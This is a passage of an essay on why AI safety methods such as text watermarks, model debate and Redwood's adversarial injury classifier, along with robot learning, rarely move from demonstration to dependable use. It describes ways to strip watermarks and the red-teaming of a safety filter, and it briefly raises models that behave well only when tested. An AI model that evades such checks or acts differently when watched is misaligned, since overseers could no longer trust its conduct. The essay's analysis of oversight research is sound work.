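A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, which lets someone with the key check whether the model wrote a passage. By 2024, Google and OpenAI both had working watermarks, but only Google had used one in its chatbot.

Dathathri, See and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the company's system, SynthID-Text, in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, which Nature published in October 2024. A simplified version works like this:

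1. A secret key and the previous four tokens determine a random-looking score of 0 or 1 for every possible next token.
2. The model draws two candidates for the next token, using its normal probabilities.
3. The candidate with the higher score wins, and a coin toss settles ties.
4. To check a passage later, a detector uses the key to work out every token's score and takes the average.

The real system holds a tournament with many rounds, each with its own scores. Ordinary text should average about 0.5. In watermarked text, if the model draws two different tokens, the chance that at least one has a score of 1 is three in four. If it draws the same token twice, the competition makes no difference. With c as the chance of drawing the same token twice, the expected average is

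0.75 − 0.25c

This explains why some text is hard to watermark. If c is 0.5, the average is 0.625, and a detector that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary passages would catch about 89% of watermarked passages of 200 tokens. If the next word is usually obvious, as in a list of capital cities, c might be 0.9. The average is then only 0.525, and the same detector would catch about 5%.

Editing also damages the watermark. A token's score depends on that token and the four before it, so the score survives only if all five stay the same. If someone replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, only about 24% of the original scores survive (0.75 to the fifth power).

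Google's researchers argued that watermarks could help people identify AI-generated text and limit its misuse. They thought companies had not adopted earlier methods because a product's watermark must preserve the quality of the text, be easy to detect and add little computation. So they made theirs work with speculative sampling, a common way to speed up text generation, and tested it on nearly 20 million Gemini responses. Users rated watermarked and ordinary responses about equally. In this case too, a company put a method into use before a journal published it. Google announced the watermark for Gemini in May 2024, five months before the paper came out.

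OpenAI's watermark grew out of work by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who spent two years on safety research at the company, according to The Decoder. In an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), OpenAI called the method highly accurate, even after some paraphrasing, but gave several reasons for holding it back. People could remove the watermark by translating the text, having another model rewrite it, or asking the original model to insert a special character between all the words and then deleting it. Even a low false positive rate would produce many false accusations across a large volume of text, and the watermark might stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language. OpenAI also considered images, audio and video riskier, so it worked on those first.

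There was also a commercial reason. Willison (2024) quotes a Wall Street Journal report on OpenAI's internal documents, which described a survey in which people worldwide favoured an AI detection tool by four to one. But the newspaper also reported that nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival product didn't. Although such surveys often exaggerate what people will do, even a small loss of users would matter to a company whose main product was a chatbot.

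OpenAI's technical objections were reasonable, but most of them apply to Google's SynthID-Text, which is also harder to detect after translation or thorough rewriting, so they can't fully explain why the two companies decided differently. Google may have cared more about identifying AI text, perhaps because it also runs a search engine, or it may have expected to lose fewer users. Neither company was waiting for university researchers to finish the method.

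OpenAI eventually changed its decision in response to the EU AI Act, which requires AI providers to make generated text identifiable by machines. It announced text watermarks on October 5, 2026, in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the system is called textGrain and that business customers who build on OpenAI's models can turn it on anywhere in the world.

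The new watermark has much the same weaknesses. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%, but only 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words.

If a university checked one such passage from each of 10,000 essays, and ChatGPT had written 1,000 of them with the watermark on, the detector would catch about 800 of those and wrongly flag about 90 of the other 9,000. One accusation in ten would be false. If every cheating student first changed a quarter of the words, the detector would catch only about 170, and with the same 90 false alarms, more than a third of the accusations would be false. Longer passages would give better results, but OpenAI had good reason to worry about false accusations. It is giving researchers access to the detector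 first.

OpenAI has been willing to use a rival's method when it suits the company. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes adopting Google's SynthID for images in May 2026 and for audio in July. So the long delay in watermarking text had little to do with rewards for novelty. The text watermark had technical limits and risked driving users away, and OpenAI started using one when European law gave it a reason to.

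### Debate between models

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate, a technique meant to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two copies of a model defend different answers and point out flaws in each other's arguments, and a person picks the winner. The hope is that lying will be harder than exposing a lie, so the best strategy will be to tell the truth.

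Suppose an answer depends on ten claims, each of those depends on ten more, and so on for six levels. The judge would have to check a million facts to verify the whole argument. In a debate, the opponent picks the weakest claim at each level, so the judge has to check only one fact. Irving and colleagues expressed the same idea using complexity theory. A judge with limited computing time who reads one argument can settle questions in a class called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle questions in PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is much larger.

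The first debate experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple classifier that saw only a few pixels, and two programs took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. Later experiments used language. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about short stories that the judges couldn't read, and compared this with a single expert who argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters on similar questions in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024).

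| Experiment | Judge | Compared with | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, four pixels | Image classifier | No debate | 48.2% | 85.2% |
| Irving and colleagues, six pixels | Image classifier | No debate | 59.4% | 88.9% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | One expert | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | Judge alone | 48% | 76% |
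| Khan and colleagues | People | Judge alone | 60% | 88% |

These gains are large, but the judges couldn't read the story or see the whole image, while the debaters could quote from it or point to parts of it. In practice, a company could often give the judge the missing information. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding. Debate consistently beat a single adviser who had to defend a randomly assigned answer. But compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, and results on other tasks were mixed.

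Earlier results had been less encouraging. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short written debates did not help people answer hard reading questions. Researchers at OpenAI had also found a theoretical problem by 2020. A dishonest debater can make an argument so long and complicated that an honest opponent knows it is wrong but can't find the mistake. If an argument has a million steps and only one is false, checking a random step will find the error one time in a million. Irving and others have since designed new rules that avoid this problem under certain assumptions, but it isn't clear how often those assumptions will hold in practice.

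Debate also takes more computation than asking a question once. If two models each speak three times and a third judges, a company has to run a model seven times for each question. That might be worthwhile for supervising an important decision, but 76% or 88% accuracy is far below what a safeguard needs.

Eight years after the proposal, debate is still mainly a research method. This fits Ngo's 2026 account of the field, in which the step beyond RLHF more or less never came. Yet debate has received more attention from researchers than most safety methods. Several teams have tested the same basic claim with different debaters, judges and tasks, and ICML gave the paper by Khan and colleagues a best paper award in 2024.

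The simplest explanation for why companies haven't used debate is that it hasn't yet worked well enough or been needed enough. RLHF improved products when people could still judge most answers themselves, whereas debate would matter most once they no longer could. Debate is therefore a poor example of a method that went unused because of rewards for novelty. But if companies wait to use debate until people can't check a model's answers, they will also have trouble checking whether debate works.

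### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research made reliability the whole aim of a project, which researchers have little reason to do if the novelty argument is right. Starting in 2021, it tried to build a filter for a language model that continued stories, so that every continuation in which somebody got hurt would be blocked. Redwood used fictional injury as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe, something hard to define that an AI system must never do.

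*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler et al., 2022) describes the project. The language model suggested a continuation, and a classifier estimated how likely it was to describe an injury. The system rejected the continuation if this estimate was above a very strict threshold. In a process called adversarial training, contractors looked for injuries that the classifier missed, and the team repeatedly added these to the classifier's training data. To speed up the search, the team also built a tool that suggested which words to change.

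On ordinary story prompts, the filter reduced the share of continuations with an injury from about 2.4% to 0.003%, or roughly one in 33,000. The strict threshold did not noticeably reduce story quality. By the 3/n rule, showing that the true rate was below 0.003% would take 100,000 tests without a failure, and people would have to read every story. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged that they were near the limit of what they could measure.

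This low rate came from the basic classifier and its strict threshold. Adversarial training did not lower it further, but it did make the classifier harder to fool on purpose. Contractors using the team's tool needed an average of 26 minutes to find a failure, up from 13, and those without it needed 44 minutes, up from 20. That is progress, but ten people using the tool for an eight-hour day would still find about 185 failures.

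The team soon added a note to its original announcement, saying that the tone had been too positive for such weak results. *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, published later in 2022, explained that the team had aimed for a system that never failed, as far as anyone could tell, and had fallen well short. Random samples still contained failures, and adversarial training had not removed some very obvious ones. The team didn't think these results showed that adversarial training can't work, because it might have made poor choices in the training process.

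Redwood's main obstacle seems to have been the difficulty of the problem, as the merits view would predict. Conference reviewers are hard to blame, since NeurIPS accepted the paper even though the filter was not reliable enough. The researchers worked at a nonprofit, chose reliability as their goal and reported how long it took to break their own system.

But the team's own explanation does not rule out the novelty argument. If poor training choices might have caused the failure, the obvious next step was to try again with better ones. Redwood moved on to other research, so it never found out whether the method could have reached its goal. The first version of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers was also unusable, but Anthropic had more reason to persist because it had a product to protect.

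## Robotics: from demonstration to dependable machine

Robotics is a useful comparison for AI safety because its gap between demonstration and use is older and easier to see. Robots have folded shirts and made sandwiches on video, but hardly anyone owns a robot that does either. The development of self-driving cars, from desert races to a paid taxi service, shows what it took to close that gap in one case.

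### What robots do outside the laboratory

In a 2026 assessment, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, graded 14 tasks for robots that work without human control. All three navigation tasks, including food delivery and underwater inspection, had reached pilot or full commercial use. Only one of the 11 industrial and household tasks, picking items of varying weight and fragility in a warehouse, had reached that stage.

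| Task | Stage | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | In production | Over 99%, possibly 99.9% |
| Underwater inspection | In production | No published figure, but probably well above 99% |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | Works in the laboratory | About 95% over one hour |
| Folding basic laundry | Works in the laboratory | 95% for T-shirts and shorts, 75% for harder items such as jeans |
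| Inserting small objects precisely | Serious limits even in the laboratory | 83% for threading shoelaces, about 52% across one company's set of hard tasks |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research | Robots have done only fragments of the task |

These figures come from different kinds of evidence. Roboticists gave the warehouse figure in interviews, while several of the others come from companies' own demonstrations. Epoch AI considers the hour-long package-sorting video notable because most robot videos are short and heavily edited.

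How reliable a robot has to be depends on what happens when it fails. Amazon's Vulcan, a warehouse arm, calls a person when it can't handle an item, so an occasional failure does little harm. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate, or about five failures. The company's robots have also folded over 200,000 towels for commercial clients, and 99% passed quality checks. The roughly 2,000 that failed could be refolded.

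Household jobs are harder partly because they have many steps. If a robot has to put away 30 things in a kitchen and handles each one correctly 95% of the time, it will finish without a mistake only about 21% of the time. That rises to about 74% if it handles each item correctly 99% of the time, and to about 97% at 99.9%.

Epoch AI explains the pattern mainly by how much error a task tolerates. A robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Companies can also design a warehouse around a robot, whereas a home changes constantly. The main obstacle is transfer, Epoch AI's term for handling new objects, places and tasks without extensive retraining. Most demonstrations show a robot trained for one task in one setting.

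Many of these demonstrations come from companies such as Figure and Physical Intelligence, which don't need a conference to accept their work, so conference reviewers can't be the only cause of brittle demonstrations. Companies may have other reasons to favour an impressive video over a year of testing, such as attracting investors.

### How researchers test robots

Anyone who wants to build on robotics research has trouble telling which methods work. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, complain that papers usually report a success rate with little information about how many times the robot tried, where the objects started or what counted as success. Observers can also disagree about whether an attempt succeeded. Three of the researchers watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two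 called this a failure and one called it a success.

Small changes in a room can matter more than the difference between two models. In one test, a shirt-folding model succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After somebody reorganised the laboratory, it failed all eight attempts from the same starting positions. If its true success rate had still been 65%, the chance of eight straight failures would have been about 1 in 4,400.

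Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend a procedure along these lines:

1. Write down exactly what counts as success before the trials, and have somebody else do the judging.
2. Start every model from the same positions, for example by matching the scene to a saved photograph.
3. Alternate between models in one session, without telling the evaluator which one is running.
4. Record which parts of the task the robot completed. One of their models served a pancake in only four of 23 attempts, but flipped it every time.
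5. Report the number of trials, the uncertainty in the results, and how the robot failed.

Common practice falls well short of this. In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) looked at 13 prominent papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that they typically used 10 to 20 trials per condition and that none reported confidence intervals. If a robot succeeds in seven trials out of ten, its true success rate could plausibly be from 40% to 89%. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per model, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field.

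Arkhangelskiy, who works at a robotics company, also ran about 600 trials of four publicly available models on a task of moving objects between bins. Moving the camera and one of the bins to opposite sides of the workspace cut one model's completion rate from 58% to 36%. That drop was larger than the gap between the two best models, so a laboratory that tested those two on different days, with the equipment in different positions, could have ranked them in the wrong order.

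### What 1,800 careful trials changed

Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute followed the recommended procedure in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). A large behaviour model learns many tasks at once by imitating recordings of people operating robots. The team trained such models on about 1,700 hours of recordings and compared them with models trained on a single task.

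They ran 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. On real robots, each model attempted each task 50 times under each set of conditions, in random order, and the evaluators did not know which model they were watching. Including earlier rounds of testing, there were nearly 2,700 real-world trials. A separate group rechecked about 27% of them and disagreed about success in 2.3% of those.

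The general models beat the specialists overall after fine-tuning on the task in question, but not consistently without it. In ordinary conditions, the fine-tuned model was clearly better on only three of 16 familiar simulated tasks. When the team changed things such as the lighting, textures and camera positions, it was clearly better on ten. A team that tested only in ordinary conditions could easily have concluded that broad training made little difference.

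Barreiros and colleagues say that many of these effects would have been undetectable with the usual number of trials, and warn that many robotics papers may be measuring noise. Their own study partly shares this problem, since 50 trials still leave a range of uncertainty 20 to 30 percentage points wide. They also trained each model only once, so they can't say how much the results would change if they repeated the training.

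The team also found that dull choices, such as how to scale the model's inputs, often affected performance more than changes to the algorithm did. After finishing the trials, it discovered that it had made a scaling mistake. Repeating the real-world tests would have cost too much, so it checked the effect in a smaller set of simulations. The corrected model did about as well in ordinary conditions and better in changed ones. This matters for judging novelty because, if a paper introduces a new algorithm and also happens to scale its data better, readers may credit the algorithm for gains that came from the scaling.

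### Is cost a good excuse?

Robot trials take a lot of work because somebody has to reset the scene and watch each attempt. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) attributes the usual 20 to 30 trials per evaluation to this work and to the variety of places a robot might work in. Better statistics can reduce the number of trials needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a method that scores how much of a task the robot completed, instead of just success or failure. A difference that would take 80 ordinary trials to establish took 18 with this method.

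But cost doesn't explain why none of Arkhangelskiy's 13 papers gave a confidence interval, since calculating one takes a few seconds. It is also a poor explanation for weak results in simulation, where trials need no robot or human supervision.

*What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examines five popular simulated tests. The most popular, LIBERO, appeared in 79 papers in March 2026 alone. Only 19.8% of claims to beat an earlier LIBERO result could be shown to be statistically significant. Some of the others may be real improvements, but most papers publish only an average score, which is often too little to tell. On RoboTwin 2.0, a newer test, the share was 73.7%, partly because there were fewer results and so larger gaps between them.

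A high score on LIBERO is also weak evidence of general ability. The test is supposed to require a robot to follow written instructions, but Jiang and colleagues built a small model that couldn't read and looked up each task by its number. It came within one percentage point of the best published result on three of LIBERO's four parts. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that models that scored above 90% on LIBERO fell to 0% on a version with changed objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings.

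Those changes went beyond anything in the models' training, so one could call them unfair. On another test, CALVIN, Jiang and colleagues moved blocks only to positions within the training range, and one model's average still fell from 4.17 to 3.14 tasks completed in a row, out of five.

Researchers could have found these problems much earlier and with few resources. This is the best evidence in robotics that publishing norms are at fault, although the norm here rewards higher scores rather than new ideas.

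### More papers than anyone can review

Robotics publishing has grown as fast as machine learning publishing in recent years. *Surviving the Paper Deluge* (Billard, Detry and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to robotics journals rose 26% in 2023 and 31% in 2024. The number of papers published by the field's main conference, the International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA), doubled over ten years to about 1,800. For 2026, ICRA received a record 5,088 submissions. The Robotics and Automation Society of the IEEE, an engineering association, runs the conference and several journals. The society says its editors sometimes have to invite 12 people to get two reviews, and since January 2026 it has tracked how many papers each member reviews and submits.

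To see how much progress these papers made, Billard and colleagues tried to read a year's work on teaching robots by demonstration. They found 347 relevant papers from 2024 and judged that 69 (20%) made notable contributions. A new formulation could qualify a paper, but so could a serious comparison against strong methods, a clear gain in robustness or convincing tests on a real robot. Most of the remaining papers offered incremental improvements or new applications, so not all researchers had abandoned existing methods for new ones.

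The 20% figure reflects the judgement of five senior researchers in one subfield, and others might judge differently. The notable papers also didn't necessarily get more citations or downloads. If that is true more widely, a researcher who does careful work on robustness can't count on recognition after publication to make up for a lukewarm review.

The study led to a debate at ICRA 2026. IEEE RAS's account of the debate, also titled *Surviving the Paper Deluge*, describes disagreement about what to do. Greg Dudek blamed a system that rewards researchers for cutting one piece of work into several thin papers, because students need papers to graduate and hiring committees lack time to read them. He wanted fewer, more complete papers but doubted that anyone could reduce the volume.

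Renaud Detry argued that reviewers often apply the same standards to new algorithms, carefully engineered systems, datasets and industrial tests, although these are useful for different reasons. Detry proposed separate tracks for them. But Detry also thinks the growth in papers comes partly from more applied systems work, which suggests that researchers can publish such work even under the present rules.

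Shigeki Sugano proposed going much further by putting all legitimate papers online first, with their code, data and videos. Researchers would evaluate them publicly under their real names, and journals would then certify the best ones. Others objected that popular laboratories would get most of the attention. Evaluators might also prefer an exciting video to a table of 350 trials, which would make the problem worse.

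### From desert races to a taxi service

Self-driving cars are the clearest case of a robot that went all the way from demonstration to public use. In 2004, DARPA, the American military's research agency, offered $1 million to the team whose car could drive itself across about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best car got a little over seven miles. DARPA doubled the prize for a second race in 2005, in which five vehicles finished a 132-mile course and Stanford's won. In 2007, six teams finished a course of about 60 miles through mock city streets with other traffic, and Carnegie Mellon won.

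The prize money rewarded finishing the course, regardless of how original the method was, and the teams improved greatly in a year and a half. This supports the idea that rewards affect how far researchers take their work. But the winning cars were prototypes. By the 3/n rule, 60 miles without a crash would show only that a car crashes less than about once every 20 miles.

Google paid for most of the next stage. It started a self-driving project in 2009 with people from the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams, and had spent $1.1 billion on it by the end of 2015, a figure revealed in a later lawsuit against Uber. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. Waymo took its first outside investment in 2020 and opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix later that year, 13 years after the last DARPA race. The project had hardly any revenue for most of that time, and the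 rewards its engineers could get from conferences would not have made up for that.

Some well-funded self-driving car companies failed too. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on its robotaxi company, Cruise. In 2023, one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian who had been knocked into its path, and California suspended the company's permits. General Motors stopped funding the service at the end of 2024. Ford and Volkswagen had already closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022. The carmakers had strong reasons to finish the work and could pay for it, so these failures are hard to blame on rewards for novelty.

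Waymo's record is now good by its own analysis. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had compared more than 270 million driverless miles, through June, with the record of comparable human drivers and found 82% fewer injury crashes. Those miles are 4.5 million times the length of the 2007 course, which is enough to support some conclusions about injuries but few about deaths. At the American average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three fatalities over that distance.

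A machine with a good average record can still fail in strange ways. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

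Since nobody was hurt, these incidents would not have changed the 82% figure. They also show why miles driven by a fleet aren't fully independent tests. When a human driver misreads a road closure, the next driver may still get it right, but every car with the same software may make the same mistake.

### What held robots back

In robotics, the delay between demonstration and dependable machine seems to be due more to the difficulty and cost of the work than to publishing incentives. Robots became dependable first in warehouses, on mapped streets and underwater, where the task was forgiving or a customer would pay for years of engineering. That fits the company-needs view. Household robots have lagged despite demand and heavy investment, which fits the merits view.

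The novelty argument has some support. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) observes that researchers have put much of their effort into widening the range of tasks and places that robots can handle, while the best models remain far less reliable than people. This may reflect a preference for new demonstrations over finished machines. But a household robot has to work in more than one kitchen to be widely useful, so if transfer is the main obstacle, as Epoch AI argues, widening the range is part of making the robot dependable.

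Publishing incentives seem to do their damage earlier, by making it hard to tell which ideas deserve years of engineering. A company with enough money can run its own trials, as Toyota did, but a small company or a university team has to rely on published success rates, many of which come from 10 or 20 attempts.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Large tests and replication should be easier in AI safety than in robotics. A team can send 3,000 requests to the weapons probe without resetting a table of objects between them, so small samples are much harder to justify. Copying a probe to another laboratory is also easier than copying a robot, its cameras and its lighting.

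The greatest difference is that people usually notice when a robot fails. They can see that it dropped a glass, and a car that enters a closed construction zone attracts the police. The owner complains, the company investigates, and the failure becomes a test for the next version. California could act against Waymo within days because the mistakes happened on a public road.

If the weapons probe misses a request, the user who got the answer has no reason to report it, so the company may never find out, or may find out only after an attack. False alarms are much easier to notice, because people complain when their homework questions are blocked. A company that learns mainly from complaints will therefore get better at reducing false alarms than at catching weapons requests, and could even make the probe miss more of those requests without realising.

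Alignment failures could be even harder to see, because a model that recognises tests might behave well only during them, a problem that a shirt-folding robot doesn't have. Waymo could also use existing police and insurance records to compare its crashes with those of human drivers. Nobody has a comparable record of how often AI models deceive people, so a company can't easily tell whether a new training method has made deception rarer or just harder to detect.

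This weakens the most hopeful lesson from self-driving cars, that a company with customers will eventually pay to finish the work. Waymo had to keep paying because everyone could see that its cars weren't ready, but a company that can't see that its alignment method has failed may think the work is done. DARPA's method of paying for results has a similar limit. Its judges could watch a car cross the finish line, but researchers would first have to work out what result would show that an AI model is honest.

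## Attempts to reward replication and reliability

If rewards for novelty keep safety methods unfinished, rewarding careful tests should lead to more finished ones. Several groups have tried or proposed such rewards. Those that measured the results did so by counting papers, and nobody seems to have tracked whether companies then adopted any of the methods.

### A journal with no novelty requirement

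Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), an online journal, opened for submissions in March 2022. According to TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, reviewers ask whether convincing evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings. The editors deliberately avoid the words "significant", "impactful" and "novel". Reviewers who can't tell whether any readers would be interested should assume that some would.

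TMLR can still reject a repeat of an old experiment if the findings wouldn't interest other researchers. Its example is a class report that reruns a paper's experiments, which may teach the students a lot but other researchers nothing. A systematic study of a published method's robustness could pass if it offered lessons that others could act on. TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* also rule out papers that merely re-implement an idea someone has already reproduced. So the first team to retest the weapons probe could probably publish its results, but the second might not be able to, even though a company would have good reason to want both sets of results.

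TMLR gives a Reproducibility Certification to papers that mainly reproduce other work, as long as they add something, such as new baselines or further analysis. *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) counts 22 certificates in 2024, up from eight in 2023. The journal also grew from 550 papers to 908, so the share with a certificate rose less steeply, from 1.5% to 2.4%. If the true share had not changed, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in five. Some of the extra certified papers may also have otherwise appeared in another journal, because TMLR began publishing the studies from an established replication challenge in late 2023.

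A paper can earn a certificate even if one of its authors proposed the idea it checks. TMLR (2026) announced two certificates in one week of May, neither for a paper about a safeguard. One went to a reproduction of a method for balancing several goals in reinforcement learning, and the other to a study of planning with a type of model that Yann LeCun, one of the study's authors, had proposed.

TMLR is also easier to get into than the main conferences. In 2024 it accepted 69% of the papers that its reviewers assessed, or 51% counting papers that authors withdrew or editors rejected without review. This would narrow the gap for the hypothetical researcher who got six times as many papers accepted by choosing first demonstrations over reliability studies. If TMLR accepted 51% of the reliability studies and conferences still accepted 30% of the demonstrations, the researcher would get 0.68 papers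 a year accepted by choosing reliability studies, or 1.2 by choosing demonstrations.

But the researcher could also send the demonstrations to TMLR, and the threefold gap from the extra time would remain. To close it, hiring committees would have to give more credit for a nine-month study than for a three-month one.

### Replication at NeurIPS

Joelle Pineau, a machine learning researcher, started the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge at ICLR in 2018. Participants picked a published paper, tried to reproduce it and reported what happened. Some universities built courses around the challenge, so many participants were students who were working partly for a grade. This is modest evidence that people will replicate papers when something other than a conference rewards them.

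NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* confirms that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge is now an official track of the conference. It also says that reproducibility studies are "not easily rewarded by the ML community's standard metric of novelty". The organisers have raised the rewards for these studies in stages. They first published them in ReScience, a journal for reproducing computational research, then moved to the better-known TMLR in 2023 and held their own conference at Princeton in 2025.

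A paper gets into the new track like this:

1. TMLR reviews the paper and accepts it, by September 30 for the 2026 conference.
2. A committee briefly checks that the paper suits the track.
3. The authors present it in Sydney alongside papers from the other tracks.

NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the arrangement as an experiment. The papers stay in TMLR and are not part of the NeurIPS proceedings, so a hiring committee may not treat them as NeurIPS papers. The track welcomes successful replications as well as failed ones, which should make reassuring results easier to publish.

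However, the track covers only claims published since 2025 in leading machine learning conferences and journals. This excludes retests of a lot of safety research, including Redwood's 2022 injury classifier and any method that a company has described only on its own website.

The track is too new to have changed what researchers work on. It will probably also be small at first, since it draws on TMLR's reproducibility papers and TMLR certified only 22 of them in 2024. By comparison, the main track of NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers in 2025.

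### A proposed track for refutations

*Position* (2025) proposes a "Refutations and Critiques" track that would cover more than reproducibility. A result can reproduce and still support a misleading conclusion, for example when a simple word list does as well as the weapons probe. The track would publish critiques of this kind, and the conference would link each one to the paper it criticised. Conferences currently have no editors with the power to correct or withdraw a paper after publication.

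Critiques can already appear in the main tracks, but the proposal argues that many reviewers don't care about the original paper, and so don't care that it was wrong, while others have worked on the original and are not neutral. Changing the written criteria may not be enough to fix this. One researcher sent a study to TMLR because the journal invites reproducibility work, and still had to push back hard against indifferent reviewers. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that TMLR's rules may not reflect how its reviewers treat such work.

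Critiques also tend to get much less attention than the work they criticise. A 2019 reply to a famous paper on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) has about 2% as many citations as the original.

Under the proposed rules, a critique would have to be rigorous and constructive and address the original paper's main claims. Reviewers would judge its significance by how influential the original was and how much the critique changed the field's understanding. The criticised authors could respond during the review. Several of the people behind the proposal wrote the re-examination of min-p, the sampling rule with the inflated GitHub count, as a sample submission.

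The proposal answers three objections. One is that the track is unnecessary, since a critique of progress in deep reinforcement learning won an award in 2021. According to the proposal, that critique covered papers up to six years old, and researchers had wasted a lot of effort by the time it appeared. Another objection is that the track would encourage petty or hostile submissions, which the rules about substance and tone are meant to prevent.

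The remaining objection is that refutations can be wrong too. Critics of a defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere first reported that it was not robust, then found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. A mistaken refutation of a safeguard could lead a company to drop a sound defence or never try it. The proposal suggests strict reviewing, possibly with several rounds of discussion between the critics and the original team.

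NeurIPS accepted *Position* as a position paper in 2025, so it considered the argument worth hearing, but it did not agree to create the track the paper proposes. Such a track would probably do more to remove false claims than to get prototypes finished. A team that retested an obscure probe and found that it worked as reported would score badly on significance, because the original was not influential and the result would change nobody's beliefs much.

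### Reviewing the plan before the results

Software engineers have had a similar argument about their own conferences. The best known is ICSE, the International Conference on Software Engineering. Massacci and Mbaka (2026), in *On the Abolition of the "ICSE Paper"*, propose replacing the ordinary research paper with two shorter steps:

1. A team submits a new idea with a detailed plan for testing it. Reviewers judge the idea and the plan before there are any results.
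2. The following year, anybody can run the planned tests and submit a report. Reviewers can no longer demand a different method.

Some journals and conferences already review a study's plan before the study is done, a format called registered reports, but usually only the original team can publish the results. Massacci and Mbaka want rival teams to test the same idea, and they expect most ideas to disappoint when someone other than the inventor tests them.

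Massacci and Mbaka searched comments from a survey about the future of software engineering, conducted before ICSE 2026, for words such as "novel", "rigor" and "replication". They reproduce comments from 53 participants, many of whom complained that reviewers undervalue replications. In a related online discussion, one person said that because of the focus on novelty, "we create many tool prototypes that are unusable in practice". This is almost exactly the argument about AI safety methods, and software engineering has a much longer record of trying to turn research into products.

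Other participants had the opposite complaint, that reviewers insist on such thorough evaluations that original ideas get rejected. Massacci and Mbaka report that complaints about neglected replications were much more common, but a keyword search of comments can't show how many software engineers hold either view. Both complaints could be true if reviewers want a new method and a flawless evaluation in the same paper, in which case splitting the paper in two would be a sensible response.

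Massacci and Mbaka think companies would naturally adopt an idea once two independent groups had validated it. Requiring a second validation does make a lucky result less likely. A probe that misses 14% of weapons requests has about a 5% chance of catching all 20 requests in a test. If two teams each write their own 20 requests, the chance that both see a perfect score is about one in 400. But if ten teams test the probe and people notice only the perfect scores, there is about an 8% chance that at least two teams get one. The rule works only if the failures get published too, as Massacci and Mbaka intend.

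Adoption is harder. Two successful tests would not make a text watermark attractive to a company that expected to lose users over it. Nobody has tried the system yet, and it could leave more ideas unfinished than now, because inventors would get a publication for a plan and nobody would have to run the tests.

### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal is a new, philanthropically funded journal for alignment research. Its organisers think that conferences put too much weight on short-term performance and that forum posts rarely get expert review. They plan to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper. Under one possible schedule, a reviewer would earn $600 for submitting a standard review of a 20-page paper a week early. That would pay for a careful reading, but probably not a week of rerunning experiments.

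A reviewer will also write a short public assessment of each accepted paper, including its weaknesses and who should read it. This could help a company choose between methods, since an ordinary acceptance shows very little about what the reviewers thought. The organisers tried both ideas at a 2025 conference for about $850 per paper. The first reviews arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer authors afterwards.

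When the organisers announced the journal in spring 2026, a reader asked whether it would accept replications of empirical work. One organiser said they had no plans to yet because they wanted to start with a narrow, theoretical scope. The organiser also suggested that replication, depending on how it is defined, matters less in machine learning than in the physical sciences, but acknowledged a strong argument for it in general.

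The suggestion is reasonable if replication means rerunning the same code, which is much easier than rebuilding a chemistry experiment. It is less convincing if replication means testing the same claim in new ways. Simpler methods beat most of the neural recommender systems that Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues managed to rerun, and rerunning the original code alone would not have shown this.

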